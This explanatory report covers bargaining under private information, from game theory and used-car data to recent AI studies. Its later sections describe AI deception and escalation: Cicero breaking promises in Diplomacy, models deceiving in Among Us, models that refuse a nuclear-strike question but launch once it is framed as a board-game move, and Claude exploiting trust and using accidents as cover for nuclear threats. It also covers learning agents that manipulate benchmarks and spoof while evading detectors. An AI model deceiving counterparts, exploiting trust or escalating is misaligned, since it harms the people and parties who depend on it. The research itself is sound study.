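Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the worst terms each side would have accepted, so they can't easily tell a missed deal from one that was never possible. Backus and colleagues (2020) studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which buyers and sellers made alternating offers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems under the same rules, summarises the findings. Sellers' offers fell and buyers' offers rose during a negotiation, much as models of repeated offers suggest. More patient buyers paid lower prices, and experienced traders got a larger share of the gain. These patterns show that people use time to bargain, but they don't show how often people miss deals both sides would have accepted.

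*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) estimates how efficient bargaining is in the United States wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy from other dealers, banks and rental companies. Each car first goes through an auction with a secret minimum price set by the seller. If the highest bid is below that minimum, which happens more than two thirds of the time, the highest bidder and the seller can bargain. The auction bids indicate how much buyers value the cars. The auction price serves as the first offer in bargaining, and sellers' responses to it put bounds on the lowest price they would have accepted.

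Of about 265,000 bargaining sequences over cars, roughly 35 per cent ended without a sale. Larsen estimates that 17 to 24 per cent of all negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, which is about half to two-thirds of the failures. Through these missed deals, the professional traders lost between 12 and 23 per cent of the possible gains.

Larsen also calculated how much of this loss was unavoidable. The best possible procedure that satisfies Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions would have fallen short of full efficiency by only $9 to $59 per negotiation. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by $377 to $1,123 for dealers' cars and by $223 to $834 for cars from large companies. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable even with private information, and resulted from the way the traders bargained. Private information still contributed, since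 traders who knew each other's limits would have had little reason to miss a good deal.

Larsen's data can't show why the bargaining fell short of the theoretical best. Alternating offers may be a poor procedure for these traders, or they may have settled into one of its worse equilibria. The theoretical best may also be unachievable in practice, because designing a procedure to reach it requires knowing how buyers' and sellers' valuations are distributed, and the traders would have to understand rules far more complicated than those of haggling.

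## Why statements about private information are not believed

If hidden limits make bargaining fail, the obvious remedy is for the agents to disclose them. In the dispute from the previous section, A demands 0.65 of the prize and accepts a 37.5 per cent risk of a fight because it doesn't know b, B's cost of fighting. If A knew b, it could demand just under 0.5 + b, and B would always accept. A could ask B what b is. Fearon similarly wonders why German leaders in July 1914 did not ask the British and Russian governments what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

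### The incentive to misrepresent

Suppose A asks B for its cost of fighting and believes the answer. If B truthfully answers 0.3, A demands about 0.8 and B keeps 0.2. If B instead claims a cost of zero, A demands only 0.5 and B keeps 0.5. B gains from this lie whenever its true cost is above zero. A therefore hears the same claim whatever B's cost is, learns nothing from it, and goes back to demanding 0.65.

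More modest claims also fail to lower A's demand. If any statement led A to demand less, every type of B that was willing to settle would make it. Fearon proved that A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of a fight stays the same, as long as statements don't directly affect either side's payoff and A doesn't choose its demand at random.

Some types of B would rather A not know their cost. If B's cost is 0.3, it keeps 0.35 when A guesses and demands 0.65, but only 0.2 when A knows the cost. The types that end up fighting, whose costs are below 0.15, could truthfully warn A that 0.65 is too much, but types with higher costs would give the same warning, so A can't tell from the warning whether it is true.

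On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this even if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how strongly Germany supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. According to Fearon, the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder for both Austria and Germany.

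### What cheap talk can convey

B's announcements convey no information because every type of B wants the smallest possible demand. Talk that has no direct effect on payoffs can convey information if different types want different responses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender whose message influences a decision that affects both the sender and the receiver.

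Suppose a branch manager knows how much money the branch needs next year. Head office knows only that the amount, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million dollars, and it sets the budget after hearing from the manager. Head office wants to grant t, while the manager wants t + d, where d is the manager's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one it wants.

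With a bias of 0.05, or $50,000, the manager can't credibly report an exact figure. If head office took reports at face value, the manager would add $50,000 to each. If head office then subtracted $50,000, the manager would add $100,000.

Vaguer reports can be credible. In equilibrium, the manager reveals only which of several intervals the need falls into, and head office grants the midpoint of that interval. A manager whose need lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two budgets, so both midpoints must be equally far from the budget this manager wants. If three successive boundaries are t₀, t₁ and t₂, this means that

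t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4d.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, derives this rule for the case in which all needs are equally likely. With a bias of 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three intervals with lengths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 add up to 1 if w is 2/15. Four intervals would add up to more than 1.2, so three is the maximum.

| Manager's report | What the branch needs | Budget |
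|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The gaps between the budgets deter exaggeration. A manager who needs 0.10 would like to receive 0.15. Reporting "low" brings 0.07, which is closer to 0.15 than the 0.30 that "medium" would bring.

Reports convey less information as the two sides' interests diverge. The last column of the next table shows how much reports in the most informative equilibrium reduce the variance of head office's beliefs about the need.

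| Manager's bias | Most reports possible | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

This also hurts the manager. Head office allows for exaggeration, so on average the branch gets only what it needs, and the vague reports cause errors that hurt both sides. The manager would be better off bound to tell the truth, but cannot make such a promise credible.

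Even when informative reports are possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the manager's reports carry no information and head office ignores them. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky cites later work that supports this view. Part of the argument is that a manager who needed nothing could credibly say so.

Some conflicts of interest don't prevent honest communication. If needs came only in steps of 0.25, a manager with a bias of 0.05 would report honestly, because even the smallest lie would bring a budget 0.20 larger than the manager wants. A comparison can also be credible when general praise isn't. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer wouldn't believe that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, since either sale earns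 the same. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But if the seller even slightly preferred to sell one of the goods, that preference could determine which one the seller calls better.

### Signals that only some types would send

An agent whose statements aren't believed may still persuade others through its actions. A costly signal is an action that reveals an agent's type because agents of other types would lose too much by taking it. Fearon lists five that states commonly use: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they broke them.

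A costly signal is not necessarily informative. Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.4, so a fight is worth 0.45 or 0.1 to B, respectively. If A believes that B's cost is low, it will settle for half of the prize. Otherwise it demands 0.6 of the prize, which leaves B with 0.4. B would fight rather than accept 0.4 if its cost is low, but would accept if its cost is high.

If B could convince A that its cost was low, a high-cost B would gain 0.1 (0.5 instead of 0.4), but a low-cost B would gain only 0.05 (0.5 instead of 0.45 from a fight). Any sum of money large enough to deter the high-cost type would also deter the low-cost type, so B could not prove that its cost was low by spending money.

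Mobilising troops can be a believable signal if it might start a war by accident, because a war hurts the high-cost type far more. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent. A high-cost B that mobilised would get 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38, less than the 0.4 it gets by giving in. A low-cost B would get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.485, more than the 0.45 it gets if war is certain. Only the low-cost type mobilises, so A can believe the signal.

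In this example the signal reduces the risk of war, since a low-cost B would otherwise certainly have fought. But Fearon points out that signals can also make conflict more likely. Suppose that without signals A would have demanded only half of the prize from every opponent. Once A expects low-cost opponents to mobilise, it takes a failure to mobilise as a sign of weakness and demands 0.6. A low-cost B must then accept a 30 per cent risk of war to get the half that it would have received anyway.

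A rising state may go to war to signal that it is stronger than others realise, if they would discount anything it said about its own army.

### When facts can be checked

An agent can lie without consequences only if the lie goes undetected. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach, in which agents can lie freely, with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie about it. Under ideal conditions, agents in the second approach end up withholding almost nothing.

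Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to buyers, with all values equally likely. Every seller has a mechanic's certificate that states the car's exact value, and can choose whether to show it, at no cost. If nobody showed it, buyers would pay the average, $5,000. Sellers whose cars were worth more would then show their certificates. The remaining cars would be worth $2,500 on average, so sellers with cars worth more than that would show theirs too, and so on. In the end, buyers assume that a car without a certificate is worthless, and every seller with a car worth anything shows the certificate. Economists call this process unravelling.

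If agents could always prove what they know, private information would seldom cause conflict, because rivals would treat every secret as an admission of weakness. But some facts can't be proved. The lecture slides *Cheap talk models (2025)* give an example from company reporting. It may be reasonable to assume that managers are either truthful or silent in the filings American companies make about particular events, because outsiders can check these to some extent. Profit forecasts are harder to police, partly because a legal safe harbour protects them. Similarly, no document can prove a government's willingness to accept casualties.

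The other side must also know that the agent has the evidence. Suppose only half of all car sellers have a certificate, and buyers can't tell which ones. A silent seller may be hiding a bad result or may never have had the car inspected. Let s be the price buyers pay silent sellers, as a fraction of $10,000. Sellers with certificates keep quiet if their cars are worth less than s, so the average value of silent sellers' cars is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × s × s/2)/(0.5 + 0.5s). Buyers pay this average, so it equals s, which gives s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers can hide any result below about $4,100. If 90 per cent of sellers had certificates, they could still hide results below about $2,400.

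Disclosure must also benefit the agent, and in the dispute between A and B it may not. If B proved that its cost was 0.1, A would demand almost 0.6, leaving B with barely more than the 0.4 it expects from a fight. Because A has all the bargaining power here, it would take nearly all the gain from B's disclosure, so even a small cost of providing proof would keep B silent.

Finally, proving a claim may help the rival. Before the war of 1904, Japan would have gained if Russia had understood how strong the Japanese army was. Fearon argues that Russia had no reason to believe announcements alone, and that explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. Suppose a plan raises B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, but only while it stays secret. If B shows A the plan to prove its strength, B's chance falls back to 0.4. Computer programs might avoid this problem by revealing a fact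 only on condition that the other side doesn't exploit it.

### Whether any procedure can guarantee peace

In the models described so far, the chance of a fight depends on details such as who makes the demand and what signals are available. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold under every possible bargaining procedure, from a single ultimatum to years of mediated talks. They used the revelation principle, as Myerson and Satterthwaite had done for trade, but changed two assumptions. First, fighting is always costly, so both sides know that some peaceful deal would benefit them both. Second, nobody can enforce a deal, so either side can still reject a settlement after seeing its terms and working out what they imply about the opponent.

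Whether any procedure can always keep the peace depends on what the agents are uncertain about. If both sides know the odds and only the costs of fighting are private, an arbitrator can propose to divide the prize according to each side's chance of winning, as the even split does for A and B. Both sides will accept, whatever their costs are.

A procedure can give types with low costs of fighting a better settlement on average only if it carries some risk of war. If it always kept the peace, high-cost types would imitate low-cost ones, at no risk to themselves. Under a procedure that always keeps the peace, every type of an agent must therefore expect the same settlement, and if costs can be as low as zero, this settlement must equal the agent's chance of winning. This explains why B's announcements, which carried no risk, could not win it better terms, while a dangerous mobilisation could.

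Private information about strength is a harder problem. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and sides of equal strength are equally likely to win. A strong side therefore expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, a fight is worth 0.55 to a strong A and the same to a strong B.

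As before, a procedure that always kept the peace would have to give all types of A the same expected share, or weak types would pose as strong ones. That share must be at least 0.55, or a strong A would fight. The same is true for B. The two shares add up to at least 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no procedure can guarantee peace, even though every combination of types has a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. When both are strong, for example, each has an even chance of winning, and an even split would give each 0.5 instead of the 0.4 they would expect from fighting.

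In general, some procedure avoids war entirely if the total cost of fighting reaches a threshold, which is the sum of the chances of winning that the strongest type of each side expects, minus 1. The threshold is 0.3 in this example. Below it, every procedure carries some risk of war unless an outsider makes up the difference, which is 0.1 here, by paying the two sides to settle. When the cost of fighting is low, the necessary payment can approach the value of the whole prize.

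Fey and Ramsay illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with historical cases. In the 1930s, British officials knew a fair amount about Germany's weapons but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Real opponents often face both kinds of uncertainty. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Fey and Ramsay (2007) found that no procedure rules out war when states are uncertain about the value of war in general.

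Even when peace is possible, the agents may use a procedure that doesn't achieve it. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, only B knows it, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize if they fight. An arbitrator could keep the peace by always giving A 0.4 of the prize and B 0.6, because A expects 0.35 from a fight and even the strongest B expects 0.55. But if A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, its best choice is 0.55, which leads to a fight 25 per cent of the time. B's private information is the same in both cases, so the choice of procedure causes the fights.

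A might still refuse arbitration, because it gets about 0.46 on average by making its own demand and only 0.40 through arbitration. Fey and Ramsay's results show when a peaceful procedure exists, but an agent that can set the terms may prefer to risk conflict.

### Software agents that understate what they want

Researchers met the same incentives when they began to design negotiating software. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives an example from a simulated world in which agents move blocks. Each of two agents wants to place one block on top of another. Either could do this alone in 2 moves, but each would use the other agent's block as a base. Satisfying both takes 8 moves, which they can divide into one job of 2 moves and another of 6.

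The worth of a goal is the largest number of moves that an agent would make to achieve it. The worth is 3 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2, so together they would make up to 9 moves. The plan takes only 8, split into a job of 2 moves and a job of 6. The agents declare their worths before negotiating. The rules treat the declarations as true and divide the apparent gain equally by drawing lots for the two jobs. If both agents are honest, agent 1 gets the short job with probability 7/8. It then makes 2 × 7/8 + 6 × 1/8 = 2.5 moves on average and agent 2 makes 5.5, so each gains 0.5.

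Agent 2 does more than twice as much work as Agent 1 only because it cares more about its goal, so it has a reason to pretend to care less. Suppose each agent can either be honest or understate the worth of its goal by 0.6. If the declared worths add up to less than 8, no deal is acceptable under the rules.

| Agent 1 declares | Agent 2 declares | Agent 1's true gain | Agent 2's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
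| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.4 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs form a game of chicken. Each agent gains by understating if the other is honest, but if both understate, they lose a deal that would have benefited both.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein looked for strategies that designers could safely build into their agents. For cases like this one, they considered having each agent declare the number of moves it would need to reach its goal alone plus half of the extra moves needed to satisfy both goals, or its true worth if that is lower. Here the formula gives 2 + 2 = 4 moves. Agent 1 would declare its true worth of 3 and agent 2 would declare 4. These add up to only 7, so the deal would fail even though neither agent was trying to exploit the other. The strategy works when both agents' true worth is high enough for them to split the extra moves equally.

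Zlotkin and Rosenschein also compared a strict rule with a tolerant one. When both agents declare that their goals are worth less than the cost of achieving them alone, the strict rule ends the negotiation and the tolerant rule lets it continue. Suppose two agents would each need 4 moves alone but only 2 each if they cooperated, and each goal is worth 3. Under the strict rule, honest agents lose a deal that would have gained each of them 1. The tolerant rule allows such deals, but it can also reward an agent for declaring a worth just high enough to keep the negotiation going. An agent would need to know a lot about its opponent to do this safely, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought such manipulation might be rare in practice.

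Agents can also lie about their goals. In another example, two agents would each need 8 moves to achieve their goals alone, but 8 moves in total would achieve both goals. If they are honest, they share the work equally, and each saves 4 moves. But suppose agent 1, which wants its block on a grey block, says that any block will do. It could achieve this pretended goal alone in 2 moves, so the rules assign it only 2 moves and leave 6 to agent 2. The only arrangement that satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's pretended goal also satisfies agent 1's real one. Agent 1 therefore gets what it wanted and saves 6 moves instead of 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism for this kind of setting that would make honesty about goals the best policy.

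## Bluffing and reputations for toughness

When agent 1 in the block world said that any block would do, it deceived agent 2. Deception is an action meant to give another agent a false belief that benefits the deceiver. It doesn't have to involve words; an army can deceive enemy pilots by setting up inflatable tanks.

A car seller who hides a bad certificate isn't deceiving buyers, because they receive no false information. An agent that overestimates its own strength and reports that estimate is mistaken rather than deceptive. A broken promise can also result from a commitment problem rather than deception, as when a factory's managers sincerely promise to treat its waste but are later tempted to dump it.

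Intention is hard to establish in software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, without implying human-like intent. Similarly, one can ask whether an AI agent would still send a misleading message if it gained nothing by doing so. The origin of the behaviour also matters. A developer may have told the agent to mislead others, the rules of a game may call for it, or the agent may have learned that it benefits from it. In the last case, the agent may deceive even where nobody asked it to.

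### A bluffing game

A defender holds a prize worth 10. A challenger can threaten to take it by force or leave it alone. One challenger in four is strong, and only the challenger knows whether it is strong. If the defender resists, a strong challenger fights and a weak one has to retreat.

| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 10 |
| Threat, and the defender yields | 10 | 0 |
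| Threat, and the defender resists a strong challenger | 2 | −10 |
| Threat, and the defender resists a weak challenger | −5 | 10 |

If the defender could see the challenger's strength, it would yield to strong challengers and resist weak ones. Weak challengers would then never make threats, and there would be no fighting.

When strength is private, weak challengers must bluff some of the time in equilibrium. If they never bluffed, every threat would be genuine and the defender would always yield, so a weak challenger would gain by bluffing. If they always bluffed, only a quarter of threats would be genuine, so the defender would always resist and the bluffer would lose 5 each time.

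If the defender resists with probability r, a bluff earns a weak challenger 10(1 − r) − 5r on average. The weak challenger is indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet when this equals zero, which happens at r = 2/3. At that probability, a strong challenger expects 10 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4.67 from threatening, so it always threatens.

If a threat comes from a strong challenger with probability s, resisting brings the defender 10(1 − s) − 10s on average, and yielding brings 0. The defender is indifferent when s = 1/2, that is, when half of all threats are bluffs. Strong challengers make up a quarter of all challengers, so bluffers must make up another quarter, which is one in three weak challengers.

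The defender needlessly fights a strong challenger with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. It calls a weak challenger's bluff with the same probability, which wastes the 5 that the bluffer loses. Together, the two sides get an average of 6.17 instead of 10.

Weak challengers gain nothing from being able to bluff, since they average 0 either way. The defender's average falls from 7.5 to 5. Strong challengers get 4.67 instead of 10, because the defender can't tell their threats from bluffs.

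A heavier penalty for failed bluffs doesn't make weak challengers bluff less often. If a weak challenger lost 20 instead of 5 by retreating, the defender would need to resist only one threat in three to keep bluffing unprofitable, and the risk of a fight would halve to 1/12. But weak challengers would bluff as often as before, because the defender's payoffs, which haven't changed, determine how many bluffs it takes to make resisting worthwhile. Weak challengers do bluff more when strong ones are more destructive. If the defender lost 40 instead of 10 by resisting a strong challenger, it would yield to every threat, and every weak challenger would bluff.

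### How a reputation for toughness works

A defender that expects more challengers may resist the first to discourage the rest. Suppose it faces ten challengers, one after another, and each sees what happened before. A challenger gains 1 if the defender yields and loses 1 if the defender resists. For each challenger, the defender gets 3 if the challenger stays away, 0 if the defender yields and −1 if the defender resists.

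If everyone knows that the defender cares only about these payoffs, fighting one challenger will not deter the next. The defender will yield to the tenth challenger because no others remain to deter. Fighting the ninth therefore cannot deter the tenth, so the defender yields to the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies back to the first challenger, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, so all ten challenge and the defender yields every time.

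Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) showed that a small doubt about the defender can reverse this result. Suppose the defender has a small probability p of being a tough type that always resists, even at a loss.

The tenth challenger stays away if it thinks the probability that the defender is tough is more than 1/2. An ordinary defender therefore wants to look tough when it meets the ninth, but if it always resisted, its resistance would reveal nothing. In equilibrium, it resists just often enough that half of the defenders who resist the ninth challenger are tough. If the ninth challenger thinks the defender is tough with probability p, it expects resistance with probability 2p, so it stays away if p is more than 1/4. This threshold halves with each additional challenger still to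 come, so for the first of the ten it is 1/1,024.

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the defender is tough, the first four challengers stay away. The fifth takes the risk because 1 per cent is below its threshold of 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. It meets resistance 32 per cent of the time, nearly always from an ordinary defender who is pretending to be tough. Both sides lose from that fight, but it improves the defender's reputation for toughness, which may keep later challengers away.

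Economists use this model to explain why an established chain of shops might sell at a loss to drive a new rival out of one town. The price war may cost more than the business the rival would take, but the chain has other towns to protect. An agent might fight over something trivial for the same reason.

The theory's predictions depend on what kind of irrationality others suspect. In another paper from 1982, the same four economists showed that a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can make selfish agents cooperate through most of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, as many experimental subjects do. So a slight doubt about an agent's type may produce cooperation as well as fights.

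### When both sides hold out

If both sides try to look tough, each may wait for the other to give in. Abreu and Gul analysed this in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 and each demands 0.6. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being an obstinate type that will never take less. Ordinary types imitate the obstinate ones, because admitting to being ordinary means settling for 0.4.

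Suppose a year's delay reduces the value of any deal by about 10 per cent. An ordinary agent that could get 0.4 by giving in now loses about 0.04 by waiting another year. If the other side gives in first, the agent gains an extra 0.2. The expected gain from waiting just offsets the loss if the other side gives in at a rate of 20 per cent a year, so in equilibrium both sides give in at that rate.

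| Each side demands | Rate at which each gives in | Average delay | Share of the prize lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% a year | 2.5 years | 20% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% a year | 15 years | 60% |

More extreme demands last longer because the side that gives in gets less, so it loses less by waiting. The table applies to ordinary agents, who would both have gained from an even split on the first day.

The delay mostly disappears when one reputation is clearly stronger. Suppose A has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate and B has a 1 per cent chance. In equilibrium, B gives in immediately 80 per cent of the time. The obstinate 1 per cent make up 5 per cent of the remaining 20 per cent of cases, so a B that is still holding out is as likely to be obstinate as A. The two then wear each other down as before.

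Reputation therefore prevents fights when one side has a clear advantage and others can see its record, as with the first four challengers. It causes fights when the two sides are evenly matched, or when an agent can only earn its reputation by fighting. Any peace it brings may also be unfair, since a reputation for toughness protects an extortionist as well as it protects a victim.

Obstinate types are more plausible among computer programs than among people. For example, a negotiating program might have a fixed instruction never to sell below $6,000, and a more flexible program could gain by imitating it.

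### Trading programs that learn to mislead

Markets provide early evidence of programs that learned to manipulate because it was profitable. Some financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a number calculated from recent trades. Someone who holds such contracts can profit overall by making trades that lose money but push the benchmark in their favor.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated benchmark manipulation. Some manipulators followed simple rules, while others used deep reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward. The manipulators earned less from trading but gained significantly more from the benchmark. Under natural assumptions, the losers included outsiders whose contracts paid when the benchmark moved the other way.

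*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites this research as a case of an agent that learned to mislead others when trained only to make a profit. However, the other traders in the simulation followed simple rules and did not consider anyone's motives, so the manipulator mainly exploited a formula. It would have deceived only an investor who took the benchmark for an honest summary of the market.

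Spoofing is closer to bluffing. A spoofer places orders that it plans to cancel, so that others overestimate demand and the price moves. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also describes work by Wang and Wellman (2020) in which spoofing could adapt to evade improving detectors but lost some of its effect as it did. In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, and found that Nasdaq data met them. This predicts that an algorithm could learn to spoof on Nasdaq, but it isn't evidence that any has.

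### Games in which lying is part of play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. Meta's program Cicero, introduced in 2022, played the game well against people. A planning algorithm chose its moves and a language model wrote its messages, which its designers tried to keep consistent with its planned moves. But in *AI Deception* (2024), Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England.

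Social-deduction games go further, because they give some players a secret hostile role that they can only play by lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play one such game, *Among Us*. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This is evidence that models are able to deceive, but it is little evidence of whether a model would lie for a user who had asked it to buy a car, because the impostor role in effect instructs the model to lie.

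Presenting a decision as a game can also change what models are willing to do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. Launching was always the best move in that game because it destroyed an opponent that could not retaliate.

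### Simulated military crises

Much of the recent evidence on threats between AI agents comes from simulated wars. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which eight copies of a model each governed a country for 14 simulated days. The agents could send messages and choose among 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

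All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested built up their armed forces, even when the simulation began without a crisis. In that setting, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 took no nuclear actions, while a version of it without safety training took them 7 per cent of the time. The study measured escalation, not deception, and all of these models are now obsolete.

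Small changes in the instructions can have a large effect. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average score by 57 per cent.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied deception by separating what an agent announced from what it did. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. On each of 329 turns, both sides made a forecast and then chose a public signal and an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but each action had a hidden numerical value. An action counted as matching its signal if their values were within 50 points of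 each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than signalled | Stopped short of signal | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 4 of 12 |

Claude matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when it took low-level actions, but usually went further than it had announced when it took more serious ones. Payne describes this as building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. The measure may exaggerate the contrast. Most conventional actions are 10 points apart, so an agent could be several steps off and still match, whereas most nuclear actions are at least 75 points from the next.

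The rules required each model to send a signal and take an action, and allowed the two to differ, but no instruction told the models to deceive. Each model saw its rival's signal only after both had acted, so a false signal could affect only what the rival expected in later turns. Random accidents sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the rival wasn't told, so a model that had signaled honestly could appear to have lied.

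The most dramatic case shows how hard it is to classify such behaviour. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but used only conventional forces. On turn 19, the final turn, it signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had expected conventional force, partly because of GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats. Although GPT-5.2's last signal was true, Payne presents this as a case of exploiting a reputation, while leaving open whether GPT-5.2 intended it.

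The way some agents treated accidents is clearer evidence of deception. They could have told their rivals that an escalation was unintended. In one case, Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats because its rival didn't know about it. The rules didn't require this, and Claude's stated reason was the advantage it expected.

A reputation for restraint was a disadvantage in games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint, acted accordingly, and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. Threats seldom worked for any model, and only 27 per cent of 285 conditional threats led the rival to de-escalate on the next turn.

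Being believed didn't guarantee peace either. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Each result comes from a single game, but both fit the theory that an agent's reputation deters others only if it is a reputation for retaliating.

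In Payne's study, no model ever made a concession, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. The scoring partly explains this, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would be disastrous. By contrast, AI players avoided war in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), where they set their own goals in a border dispute between two nuclear powers and described their moves freely. They avoided it even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's study mattered.

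The simulation may add to the escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended wargames a language model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. For instance, Rivera and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the daily account of events that every agent then responded to. Matlin argues that such games can expose failures but can't establish that a system is safe.

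Inconsistent choices may also make it hard for AI agents to earn a reputation for toughness or honesty. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on what a state should do in various nuclear scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and mostly only threatening. But when the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. A rival can learn little from the past behaviour of an agent that might choose differently if the same crisis happened again.

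## How AI agents bargain with private information

In theory, private limits lead rational bargainers to demand too much, misstate what they need and miss some deals. Language models learn to negotiate largely from human writing, so they may not behave this way. To test this, researchers give each of two agents a private limit, have them negotiate, and compare the result with both limits. This shows which failed negotiations could have succeeded, something Larsen could only estimate for used cars.

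Studies of this kind of bargaining measure how many of the possible deals the agents close and how the agents divide the gain. Only a missed deal counts as a conflict here, because an uneven split wastes none of the gain.

### How often possible deals fail

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents haggle over groceries in a double auction that lasted up to six rounds. Agents sent a message with each offer. The researchers compared four conditions: both agents knew each other's price limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An uninformed agent knew only the range that contained the other's limit. Five models played against copies of themselves, 80 times in each condition.

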